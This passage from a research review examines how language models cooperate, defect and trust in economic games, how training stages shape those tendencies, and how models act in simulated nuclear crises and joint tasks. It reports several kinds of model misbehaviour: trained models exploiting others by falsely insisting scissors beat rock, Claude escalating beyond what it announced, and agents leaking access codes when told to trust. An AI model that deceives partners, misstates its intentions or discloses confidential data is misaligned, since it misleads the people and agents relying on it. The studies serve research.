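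A selfish player may have a reason to contribute when playing itself. If both players are sure to choose alike, contributing everything earns each of them 16 points a round, and contributing nothing earns each 10. This can't explain why public-spirited models contributed less. Long and Teplica suggest that those models may have been wary of defection, but the models seldom wrote about playing themselves.

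In a third experiment, four real copies of a model played together, and the effect changed direction again. Public-spirited copies of Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when told they were playing themselves, and public-spirited copies of Llama 4 Maverick contributed up to 1.5 points more. Selfish Llama copies contributed less. Telling GPT-4o copies that they were playing themselves made no significant difference.

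The partner's name may matter less than what a model infers from it. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analyzed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models. They found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves.

### What is rational against a similar partner?

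The dispute over whether to cooperate with an exact copy also applies to partners who are only similar. For example, a player in a single round of the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 might think there is a 90 percent chance that the partner will make the same choice.

In evidential decision theory, a player judges an action by the payoff they should expect given that they take it. If the player cooperates, the partner probably cooperates too, and the expected payoff is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 points. If the player defects, the partner probably defects too, and the expected payoff is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 points, so cooperating is the better choice under this theory.

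Under causal decision theory, the player ignores the correlation and uses the same probability that the partner will cooperate for both options. If that probability is 50 percent, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3. The theory recommends defecting at every other probability too.

Defenders of the evidential answer can argue that it earns two copies 3 points each instead of 1, and a causal theorist can reply that either copy would have earned 5 by defecting alone. An experimenter who counts cooperation with a copy as a mistake, or defection as distrust, takes a side in this dispute.

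Even under evidential theory, the threshold for cooperating depends on what a partner who doesn't match the player does. The earlier figure of one third assumes that such a partner always defects. If the partner always does the opposite of the player, cooperating is better only when the chance of a match exceeds five sevenths, or about 71 percent. A player told that its partner is "50 percent similar" could therefore reasonably cooperate or defect.

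Similarity can support cooperation without evidential reasoning if the players choose policies instead of single moves. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues studied players who submit policies and then receive a signal of how different the two policies are. Suppose both submit the rule "cooperate only if we are nearly identical". If one player switches to constant defection, the policies differ, so the partner also defects and the player who switched earns 1 point instead of 3. Because the choice of policy causes the partner's response, a causal theorist can endorse cooperating.

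### Similarity scores

Kundu and colleagues gave their nine models only a score for how similar the two players' reasoning was, which the models could not affect. They told each model that both players were independently trying to maximize their own points, and asked for a decision in a single round. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each model answered ten times at each score.

The six models that switched from constant defection to constant cooperation first cooperated fully at scores between 60 and 80 percent. In the researchers' formal model, which treats the score as the chance that the partner will change its move in the same way, the threshold for cooperating is 50 percent with these payoffs.

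The models responded to changes in the payoffs much as the formal model predicts. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50 percent and had no clear effect on their choices. Adding 3 points to a player's payoff when their partner cooperates lowers the threshold to 20 percent, and adding 7 lowers it to 10 percent. With these larger benefits, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B cooperated almost every time once the score reached 10 to 30 percent.

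By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate rose to 70 percent at a score of 80 percent, then fell to zero at higher scores. In one answer at 100 percent, it reasoned that defecting was the dominant strategy and that an identical partner would notice this too, so both would defect. GPT-5.4 Mini argued the same way. Both models based their expectation of defection on their own reasoning and showed no sign of suspicion toward strangers.

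Scores that carried no information also influenced the models. One version of the prompt said the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally disregarded this score, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when it reached 100 percent. Gemini, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told that a score existed but was unavailable. When the prompt gave the percentage by which the players differed, Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected and Gemma cooperated only when it was zero. A model that cooperates with a "similar" partner may therefore be responding to the friendly wording as well as to evidence of similarity.

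Models also rated similarity generously. When the researchers measured similarity by comparing answers to very difficult exam questions, the models agreed so rarely that the low scores led to almost constant defection, with an average payoff of 1.02 points. When the models instead read each other's answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62, compared with 2 for full cooperation.

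In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the Nash equilibrium for AI agents. In their theory, an agent is uncertain about its own decision process and treats its deliberation as evidence about what a similar partner will do. They report that agents planning this way consistently settled into cooperation in simple dilemmas. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents could infer similarity from records of earlier play. Tewolde and colleagues found that without such information, recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, so the theory doesn't describe how models treat an unknown partner.

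Kundu and colleagues' stag hunt offers more direct evidence about unknown partners. Two players who both hunted stag earned 5 points each, a lone stag hunter earned nothing, and hunting hare always earned 3. A player who wants points should hunt stag only if the partner is at least 60 percent likely to hunt it too. All five models tested defected against an unknown partner in the dilemma, but they hunted stag at high rates when given no similarity score. The prompt told them to maximize their points in both games, so the pattern fits players who defect when defecting dominates and otherwise expect a stranger to cooperate.

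Low similarity scores made the models hunt stag less often. Both decision theories allow this change here, because a partner who reasons differently may well choose hare. Claude Haiku 4.5 became more cautious at any score below 80 percent, but it still hunted stag at least half the time, even when the prompt said that its partner was not similar at all.

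## Does training create the default?

Training can push a model toward or away from cooperation, depending on what the developer rewards. In seven families of small open models, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant lowered average cooperation in most long games. Cooperation fell most when the models learned from example answers. The trained models still relied on each other when cooperating could benefit them within the same round, so they look more short-sighted and self-interested than distrustful.

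### The stages of training

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. A base model may be able to reproduce a textbook explanation of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it has not learned to answer questions as an assistant does. The developer then trains it on example conversations, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Later stages train the model using judgments of answers, such as which of two answers people prefer or whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct.

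A habit of defecting could come from any of these stages. Affonso found differences between developers, but we can't tell from them which stage is responsible, because companies' models differ in many ways at once. A better test compares one model before and after each stage.

### Seven families, three stages

In *Coopshift*, Liu and colleagues made this comparison with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model family, they tested the base model, the version trained on examples and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of the same model played each other for 200 rounds and were told in the prompt that each round had a 99 percent chance of being followed by another.

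In the donation form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of three players can give up some of their own payoff to benefit the other two. In the shared-resource game, players choose whether to take a little or a lot. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone benefits if at least one player gives up some of their own payoff.

The table shows average cooperation when the models could see the last forty rounds, under the payoffs that most favored cooperation. The last row gives the average claim in the traveler's dilemma, scaled so that the lowest allowed claim is 0 percent and the highest, which is the cooperative choice, is 100 percent.

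| Game | Base | After examples | After preferences or rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation dilemma | 54% | 16% | 12% |
| Shared resource | 68% | 31% | 24% |
| Public goods | 60% | 43% | 42% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 81% | 52% | 46% |
| Assurance game | 87% | 81% | 85% |
| Traveler's dilemma (claim) | 40% | 67% | 63% |

Cooperation also fell in the trust game. Averaged over six games, extending the visible record from two rounds to forty lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the base models, 8 points after example training and 11 points after the last training stage. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. In these model families, most of the effect of a longer record is therefore already present after example training.

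The models had instructions to maximize their long-run points, so the results don't measure a default stance in the strict sense. Assistants, unlike base models, learn to follow such instructions, and this could account for part of the change.

### Were the base models choosing at random?

In the donation dilemma, the base models cooperated 54 percent of the time on average, both when donating helped the others most and when it helped them least. This is close to what random choice would produce, but the average combines very different models, so individual models may not have been guessing. If they were, training replaced guessing with attention to the payoffs. The next table shows each family's cooperation rate for the base model, after training on examples, and after the last stage, again at the most favorable payoffs.

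| Base model (trained family) | Donation dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 100% → 8% → 3% | 99% → 97% → 98% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 96% → 12% → 6% | 99% → 87% → 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Tülu 3) | 91% → 16% → 7% | 99% → 81% → 88% |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr) | 47% → 32% → 19% | 75% → 80% → 86% |
| InternLM2 7B | 43% → 38% → 41% | 41% → 71% → 85% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2% → 1% → 2% | 98% → 90% → 82% |
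| Qwen3 8B (Nemotron-Cascade) | 1% → 6% → 3% | 100% → 59% → 71% |

Only two of the seven base models donated about half the time. InternLM2 comes closest to choosing at random, because it cooperated between 35 and 46 percent of the time in all five games with identical roles and two options, whatever the payoffs. But its choices were not entirely random, since its cooperation fell by nearly 8 points when it was given a longer record.

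The three base models that almost always donated may not have been generous either. They also usually cooperated in the other two-option games, but their average claims in the traveler's dilemma were only 4 to 31 percent of the way up the scale. A habit of picking the first option would explain both results if the prompts listed cooperation first in most games and the lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma. The option labels in *The Memory Curse*, whose framework Liu and colleagues built on, followed that order in several games. If Liu and colleagues used the same order, much of the fall in donation rates from nearly 100 percent could reflect models losing this habit rather than becoming less generous.

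Even before post-training, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 almost never donated, but they almost always joined the project in the assurance game. Post-training therefore did not create the tendency to defect in these two models. Tewolde and colleagues have speculated that developers now train all their models on text from earlier reasoning models, which might explain why a base model would play this way.

The trained models did respond more to incentives on average. When the return on each point contributed to the public good fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the base models' cooperation fell by about 3 points and the trained models' by about 10. In the donation dilemma, the trained models' cooperation fell by only about 2 points as the benefit to others shrank. But a player who cares only about its own points in the current round has no reason to respond to that change, because it still gives up the same number of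 points by donating.

### Distrust or self-interest?

The assurance game helps separate the two. Each of three players can take a safe 3 points or join a project that needs either two or all three of them to join. With the largest reward, a successful project pays 4.2 points to each player who joined, and a failed one pays nothing. A self-interested player should join if the chance of success is above 71 percent. If the project needs all three players and the partners decide independently, the player must be about 85 percent sure that each partner will join.

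After the last stage of training, the models joined 85 percent of the time. They still joined 76 percent of the time when success paid only 3.15 points, which makes joining worthwhile only if the chance of success is at least 95 percent. Players who generally expected betrayal would have taken the safe option.

Donating requires far less trust. At the most favorable payoffs, if all three players donate, each gains 1.4 times the cost of a donation in every round, or about 140 times the cost over an average game of 100 rounds. A player who defects from the start against two conditional cooperators gains 2.4 times the cost, once. A player who donates first to two constant defectors loses the cost, also once. If p is the chance that both partners are conditional cooperators, and they are otherwise both constant defectors, donating first is better when

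140p − (1 − p) > 2.4p,

or when p is above about 0.7 percent.

A player too distrustful to donate should therefore also stay out of the project. The trained models rarely donated but usually joined, which fits players who consider only the current round, where donating always loses points and joining can earn some. Playing this way isn't good in the long run, and Liu and colleagues found that the trained models earned fewer points on average than the base models in the donation dilemma and the public goods game.

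These rates cover 200 rounds of play between copies, so they don't show what the models believed at the start. A low donation rate could follow early cooperation that broke down, and a model could keep joining the project because it has seen its partners join.

In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer always receives the benefit minus the cost, while a player who holds back gets the whole benefit if someone else volunteers and nothing otherwise. A self-interested player who distrusts the others, expecting them to do nothing, should therefore cooperate by volunteering. Training lowered volunteering from 81 to 46 percent, the opposite of what growing distrust would produce in such a player.

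We can also compare these rates with an equilibrium in which three self-interested players each volunteer with the same probability, p. The players are indifferent between volunteering and not volunteering when (1 − p)² equals the cost divided by the benefit, so p is 65 percent when volunteering costs an eighth of the benefit and about 6 percent when it costs seven eighths. The base models volunteered 81 and 70 percent of the time, respectively, and the fully trained models 46 and 34 percent. At the higher cost, the trained models were much closer to equilibrium than the base models, but their rate still fell too little as the cost rose.

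A preference for doing nothing could also lower donations and volunteering. Affonso cites experiments on moral decisions in which training on human feedback strengthened models' biases, including a bias toward inaction far larger than people's. But a strong bias toward inaction should also have kept models out of the assurance project.

The family built on Qwen3 is the most likely to have become more cautious with training. It joined the project almost every time as a base model and 59 percent of the time after example training. The 59 percent averages the version that needs two players and the version that needs three, so the model may have joined when two were enough and held back when success depended on everyone. If so, it needed more confidence in its partners to join than the base model did.

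### What later training adds

Liu and colleagues also followed this NVIDIA-trained family through seven stages. The table shows average cooperation in six games, for a single decision and for repeated play with forty visible rounds.

| Latest training | Single decision | Repeated play |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 58% | 54% |
| Example answers | 39% | 46% |
| Human preferences | 51% | 39% |
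| Following instructions | 66% | 56% |
| Mathematics | 63% | 58% |
| Programming | 60% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 60% | 54% |

The instruction-following stage rewarded the model for keeping to explicit constraints on its answers, and cooperation in repeated play rose by 17 points. The later rewards for correct mathematics and working code each changed cooperation by only 1 or 2 points, so at least in this family, they did not turn the model into a defector. The finished model was about as cooperative as the base model, but a longer record lowered its cooperation by 10 points, compared with 6 for the base model.

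A test that uses only single decisions can miss such changes. Across all seven families, the last stage of training raised contributions to the public good by about 9 points when models made a single decision, but lowered them by about 1 point in repeated play with forty visible rounds.

### Does training make models follow norms?

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their trained counterparts on a different task, predicting people's moves in games. They gave each model the record of a game a person had played, and compared the probability it assigned to the person's next move with the move the person made. In games of several rounds, including bargaining and a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the base model predicted people better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

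The result reversed in one-shot games, where the trained model did better in 57 of 71 pairs. This reversal held for all 12 types of game tested, including dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games. Trained models also did better in the first round of the bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, when the players had no history. In one-shot games, their predictions correlated more strongly with equilibrium play than those of base models, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.28.

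Shapira and colleagues conclude that training shifts models from how people do behave toward how people should behave, but they use "should" in two senses. They say human raters reward cooperative and fair answers, yet they measure closeness to a norm by the Nash equilibrium, which in a one-shot dilemma means defecting. A correlation across 2,416 games of many types doesn't show which of these norms training moves models toward in the dilemma. The study also tests models' predictions of what people will do, and a model could expect people to defect without defecting itself.

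Their account of preference training does explain why similar training can leave models with different defaults. In a common form of this training, developers reward preferred answers but penalize the model for moving too far from its starting point. The ideal result is

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the reward for a cooperative answer exceeds the reward for a selfish one by 2β. Training then multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 7.4. A model that started at 50 percent would end at 88 percent, but one that started at 2 percent would reach only 13 percent.

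Other evidence confirms that post-training makes models behave less like people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested models on nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. Base models predicted the responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The gap was small but grew across generations of Qwen models, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The results cover many kinds of task, so they don't show whether post-training made the models more selfish or more generous. But post-training may partly explain any gap between an assistant's cooperation rate and a person's.

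### Training models on the games themselves

The strongest evidence that training can create a stance comes from experiments that change only the reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues had models play complete games against copies of themselves. After each batch of games, the training algorithm increased the probability of choices that had led to more points than the average for comparable games.

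In a repeated dilemma with its name removed and its moves labeled A and B, every model started out earning more than constant defectors would. Each copy was then trained to maximize its own points. Defecting earns more against whatever the partner is doing at that moment, so both copies learned to defect, and their earnings fell to the level of mutual defection. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily.

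The researchers also designed a game in which two players exchange messages and then divide coins. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands together determine which player gets 10 points per coin and which gets 1. The players score highest overall if they reveal their hands honestly and let the coins go to the player who values them more. Models trained to maximize their own points revealed their hands honestly but then asked for all the coins.

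Piche and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with different rewards. Two players trained on their own points earned 27.5 points each per round, while two trained on their combined score earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum. But these cooperators couldn't defend themselves against a greedy player, earning 17.5 points while it earned 50.6.

A third method, Advantage Alignment, produced players that reciprocate. A player's advantage at a given move is how much better it does than average after that move. The method replaces the player's own advantage with

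own advantage now + β × partner's advantage now × own past advantages,

where β sets the weight of the new term and recent moves count for more. If the player has been doing well, the new term favors moves that help its partner. If it has been doing badly, the term favors moves that hurt its partner. In the dilemma, the trained model opened with cooperation, kept cooperating with cooperators and defected against defectors. Two of its eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and an attempt to train OLMo 3 on the coin game in the same way failed.

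These players all began as the same model, so the reward must have caused the differences between them. But the greedy players may have learned to defect without learning distrust, because their training rewarded defection whether or not the partner cooperated. The researchers did not check what the models predicted their partners would do.

A model that often defects may not be wary of other players, either. In the coin game, a newly trained Qwen model learned to exploit OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, sometimes by insisting that scissors beat rock. In a single training run, another Qwen model learned to exploit GPT-5 Nano, which almost never cooperated in Affonso's games. Both OpenAI models were using little reasoning.

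Training on examples can also affect behavior outside the game. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 400 examples to give it selfish or moral preferences, and the training also changed how it set prices in a simulated market with two sellers.

Even training in games full of deception needn't teach general suspicion. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) studies models trained on games such as Avalon, in which some players hide hostile roles. The models became good at inferring other players' roles and predicting their next moves. A player who suspected everyone would do badly at this task, which requires telling friends from enemies. The models learned to sway other players' votes only when the reward explicitly included this influence.

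Piche and colleagues point out that current training usually treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. A company that used this method to train agents that deal with each other could produce defectors without intending to. It is not known whether any company's training has already done so, so these experiments show only a possible cause of GPT-5 Nano's defections.

### What the pretraining text contributes

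A model might also pick up its stance from its pretraining text. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the internal surge toward cooperation in Llama-3-8B is stronger in the base model than in the assistant. The base model's probability of cooperating peaks at about 99 percent and, unlike the assistant's, doesn't drop at the last layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos suggest, as an interpretation rather than a result, that the base model absorbed a cooperative bias from the tone of human writing.

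The base models in *Coopshift* give this idea mixed support. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 donated 91 percent of the time, but OLMo 3 and Qwen3 almost never donated, even though they also learned from large collections of human text. Option order could also matter, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos listed "Cooperate" before "Defect" in their prompt.

Textbooks and articles on game theory could have the opposite effect. Shapira and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about one-shot games that later training reinforces the textbook answers. The Llama-3-8B assistant's results fit this explanation, since it almost always defected when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperated about half the time when it didn't. The base model was presumably trained on much of the same text but still leaned toward cooperating in the named game. Pretraining may teach a model the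 textbook answer, and post-training may make the model more likely to use it.

The instructions could also account for some of the difference between the base model and the assistant. The prompt described the model as a rational agent and included instructions to maximize its payoff, and assistants follow such instructions better than base models do. But this can't explain why the assistant defected less when the game had no name, because the prompt still included the instructions. None of these studies varied the pretraining text. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one without the passages on game theory, and have both play the dilemma with and without its name. If only the model trained on those passages defected more when the game was named, the passages would be the source of the habit.

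## Does the stance carry over to crises and joint work?

A model's caution in small games is a poor predictor of how it behaves in a simulated crisis or a shared task. In Pal and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma tests, Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated on the first move, but it threatened to destroy cities in most of its simulated nuclear crises. Several newer models spend more on checking a partner's work than the checks save, while some older ones become easier to persuade after a short friendly chat. Distrust explains only a small part of this behavior, and it doesn't act like a single trait.

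### Leading a nuclear power

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing fictional nuclear powers in 21 two-player games. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced what it intended to do, and chose what it would actually do, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time.

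The models chose from 30 options, which Payne described only in words. Each option had a hidden score: 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the capital and population centers. Eight options had negative scores and ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender. In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of them. The mildest option the models chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times.

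Because Payne recorded forecasts separately from actions, we can check whether the models expected more aggression than they met.

| Model | Average error in forecasts of the opponent | Actions that matched the announcement | Average action score, without and with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 points too aggressive | 72% | 187 → 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55 points too aggressive | 50% | 183 → 180 |
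| GPT-5.2 | 43 points too peaceful | 75% | 78 → 200 |

Only Gemini noticeably overestimated its opponents' aggression. Claude escalated as much as Gemini, but its forecasts were almost unbiased, so any distrust it had was mostly justified. GPT-5.2 was too trusting. A few wrong forecasts about nuclear weapons could account for much of Gemini's average overestimate, because a limited nuclear strike scores 350 points more than all-out conventional war.

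Believing an opponent's announcements didn't lead to restraint either. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet their game reached nuclear use in the fourth turn and ended in the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played 40 turns without going beyond hints about nuclear weapons. The outcome depended on what each side was credibly going to do. Claude's own announcements were reliable at low levels of conflict, but when it took actions scoring between 200 and 500, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. This makes Claude less trustworthy, but it doesn't show that Claude distrusts others.

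### What the rules rewarded

Payne compares the game to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but two players who both held back gained no territory, whereas two cooperators in the dilemma both do well. The side that took the higher-scoring action usually gained territory from the other, and a large enough lead won the game. Apart from the loss of forces and the risk of mutual destruction, escalating was the better choice whatever the opponent did, since a concession could only lose territory. A model's choice to escalate, like defection in a single round of the dilemma, therefore doesn't show what it expected the opponent to do.

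The scenario texts pushed in the same direction. In one, three allies would reconsider their commitments if the model backed down. In another, the opponent might launch a nuclear attack within hours, and "success requires decisive nuclear action". One leader's briefing described the rival as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk. The software also dropped events from the prompt after five turns, except for major betrayals. So if a model predicted the worst, the prompt may explain why.

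Payne replies that the models behaved very differently under the same descriptions, so the descriptions can't have dictated their choices. This is a good argument about the differences between models. In a scenario that warned of an imminent attack, for example, Claude opened against Gemini by returning to pre-crisis positions because the intelligence was uncertain. In the same scenario, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on GPT-5.2 by the fourth turn. But the reply doesn't explain why none of the three models ever made a concession. To find out whether that comes from the models, an experimenter would need a version of the game that could reward compromise.

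GPT-5.2's behavior before a deadline resembles its play in small games. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. In the last turn of one deadline game, it was behind on territory, reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover" and ordered a limited nuclear strike. In the repeated dilemma that de Melo and colleagues studied, GPT-5.2 also defected in every final round, even against partners it expected to cooperate. In both settings, it seems to respond more to having no later turns than to fear of the other side. However, the deadline scenarios also had more threatening storylines, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

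Some of the study's headline numbers overstate the models' aggression. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but a game counts if it includes even one action scoring 450 or more, and such actions include threats against cities that involve no strike. Payne lists only 28 such actions before the final turn of a game. GPT-5.2 also appears to have started all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower option and a random "accident" in the software raised it. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, fairly objects to counting these accidents as the model's behavior, since accidents could only escalate.

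### Crisis advice without a score to win

Models look more restrained when they give advice and have no territory to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a real country should do in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9 percent of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation 58 percent of the time.

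The comparison is rough because GPT-5.2 is the only model in both studies, and a single recommendation is very different from a long contest. Still, it is evidence that models can choose restraint in a crisis.

The models' recommendations depended heavily on the country. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers for North Korea and about 10 percent for the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike changed no model's rate by more than about 8 percentage points. In a smaller set of answers that the researchers read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The recommendations were partly predictions of what each country would do, so they are weak evidence of the models' own stance. Language can matter too. Touchent (2026), in *Don't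 Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers matched for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 recommended nuclear threats more often than most models, but 78 percent of its nuclear answers were to prompts where it also gave non-nuclear answers. Its high rate therefore reflects inconsistency at least as much as a stable preference for force.

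### Reducing escalation with simple changes

Randomness can make a model look aggressive. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) adapted a wargame from a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which all five of the older models tested escalated. In the new version, a small model, Mistral 7B, played eight countries over 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter varied the temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words, and separately added short instructions to the prompt.

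| Condition | Average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Temperature 1, plan to avoid provoking others | 4.61 |
| Temperature 1, think about de-escalation | 2.76 |

The scoring may explain part of the temperature effect. Peace talks score −2 and nuclear attacks score 60, so a rare random choice can raise the average much more than it can lower it. Other countries may then respond to that choice. Neither a lower temperature nor a request to think about de-escalation gives the model new information about the other countries. If the model had escalated mainly because it firmly expected an attack, such small changes should have had less effect.

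The experiment tested one weak model, with ten runs per condition, and every condition still led to some escalation. Elbaum and Panter also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so less escalation doesn't necessarily mean better play. A country that holds back when an attack is coming could do worse.

### What a check on a partner is worth

In joint work, researchers can calculate how much caution makes sense. Suppose a partner hands over a draft that is either right or wrong. A player loses 10 points by using a wrong draft and 3 by redoing the work. If the draft is 90 percent likely to be right, using it means losing 1 point on average, which is better than redoing it. A player with a perfect check would redo only the wrong drafts and lose 0.3 points on average. The check is therefore worth 0.7 points, and a player who gives up more than that for it is too cautious.

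The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Chance that the draft is right | Best choice without a check | Average cost without a check | Average cost with a free check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Redo it | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 50% | Redo it | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 70% | Either | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 90% | Use it | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 99% | Use it | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

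A check is most useful to someone who is unsure what to do, because information that can't change a decision has no value. A person who strongly distrusts the partner should skip the check and redo the work. Frequent checking is therefore not a direct measure of distrust.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, applied this kind of calculation to 324 scenarios, such as dividing up jobs or choosing between advisers. Each scenario had three decisions in a row, and the prompts gave the partners' chances of success and the cost of every mistake, check and safeguard. The correct option was the one with the lowest sum of its expected cost now and the expected cost of the best decisions afterward.

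The seven models made the correct choice between 81 and 99 percent of the time. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, got all three decisions right in 97 percent of scenarios, so not all language models are excessively cautious.

The other six models often paid too much for information. In 32 scenarios, they could test one of two partners before starting work, but no test was worth its price. Claude Sonnet 5 bought one anyway in 29 of these scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary tests the models bought, 61 would have been worthless even if free. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced later costs by only 0.046.

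### Is this caution a form of distrust?

The models seem to have bought unnecessary tests mostly because they misjudged what the results were worth. One of the two partners in those scenarios could later change, and 107 of the 108 unnecessary tests were of the other partner, whose result would stay relevant, so the models evidently recognized which information would last. Some models also made the opposite mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, skipped the test eight times in 42 scenarios where it was worth buying.

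Gemini and Claude Sonnet 5 responded to evidence about their partners but bought too much protection. In a scenario about contracts, the cheapest plan was to keep the basic contract after a partner succeeded and switch to one that rewards performance after a failure. Both models instead chose the performance contract after a success and, after a failure, an even more protective contract that guarantees a result.

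If such errors came from pessimistic estimates of the partner, giving the models the exact probabilities should correct them. Chu and Huang tried this in 24 scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones, and GPT-6 Luna corrected four of six but made three new ones. The sample is small, but the models seem to have had trouble both estimating the probabilities and using them.

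Claude Sonnet 5's choices are especially hard to explain by distrust. In seven pairs of matching scenarios, one version let it learn about a partner by buying an audit, and the other by arranging the work so that the partner's results would be visible. It bought the audit all seven times, but when it could learn from the work, it always chose the option with the lowest immediate cost. In a similar route-planning scenario, relying on one adviser costs slightly more at first than booking routes from two (1.860 compared with 1.837), but it shows whether that adviser is good and lowers the expected cost over all three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681. A model that distrusted its partner should seek this information in either form, but Sonnet seems to seek it mainly when the prompt presents it as a check.

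### When measures of trust disagree

A model can say it trusts a partner without acting as if it does. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) measured trust in three ways in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*. They gave models a questionnaire designed for close relationships, asked them to invest up to $100,000 with a partner, and tested whether the partner could change their answers to contentious questions. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself.

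Even without any attempt to build trust, the models ranked differently depending on the measure. With the largest budget, Gemini invested the least, about a third of the money on average, while GPT-4o invested about 71 percent. But Gemini was the easiest to persuade. It changed its answer to 78 percent of the yes-or-no questions when its partner argued against it, compared with 36 percent for GPT-4o.

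The researchers then tried to build trust through friendly conversation, prewritten messages or a description of a long partnership. GPT-4o reported trusting its partner much more but invested only slightly more. DeepSeek's questionnaire answers hardly changed, and it invested less when large sums were at stake. All three models became easier to persuade, although the arguments stayed the same. Across the different ways of building trust, the three types of measure (questionnaire answers, investments and persuasion) had either weak or strongly negative correlations with each other.

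Those correlations need some caution because a model that already invests everything can't invest more, which limits how far trust-building can raise its score. A model may also change its answer out of a wish to please rather than out of trust, and Buyl and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire answers reflect the same wish. Either way, a model's statement that it trusts or distrusts a partner is weak evidence of how it will treat that partner.

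The results on persuasion also show that models can trust too easily, since a friendly chat on an unrelated topic is no reason to believe someone's argument about politics or science. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a related danger. One agent held confidential information, another asked for help with a task, and the researchers set the first agent's trust to low, medium or high. At higher trust settings, the agents completed more tasks but also disclosed more than they needed to. In a submarine repair scenario, for example, highly trusting agents often gave away part or all of an access code. The trust setting made the agents less strict about refusing requests, so the experiment shows the risk of telling an agent to trust, not how trusting it is by default.

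### One trait or several habits?

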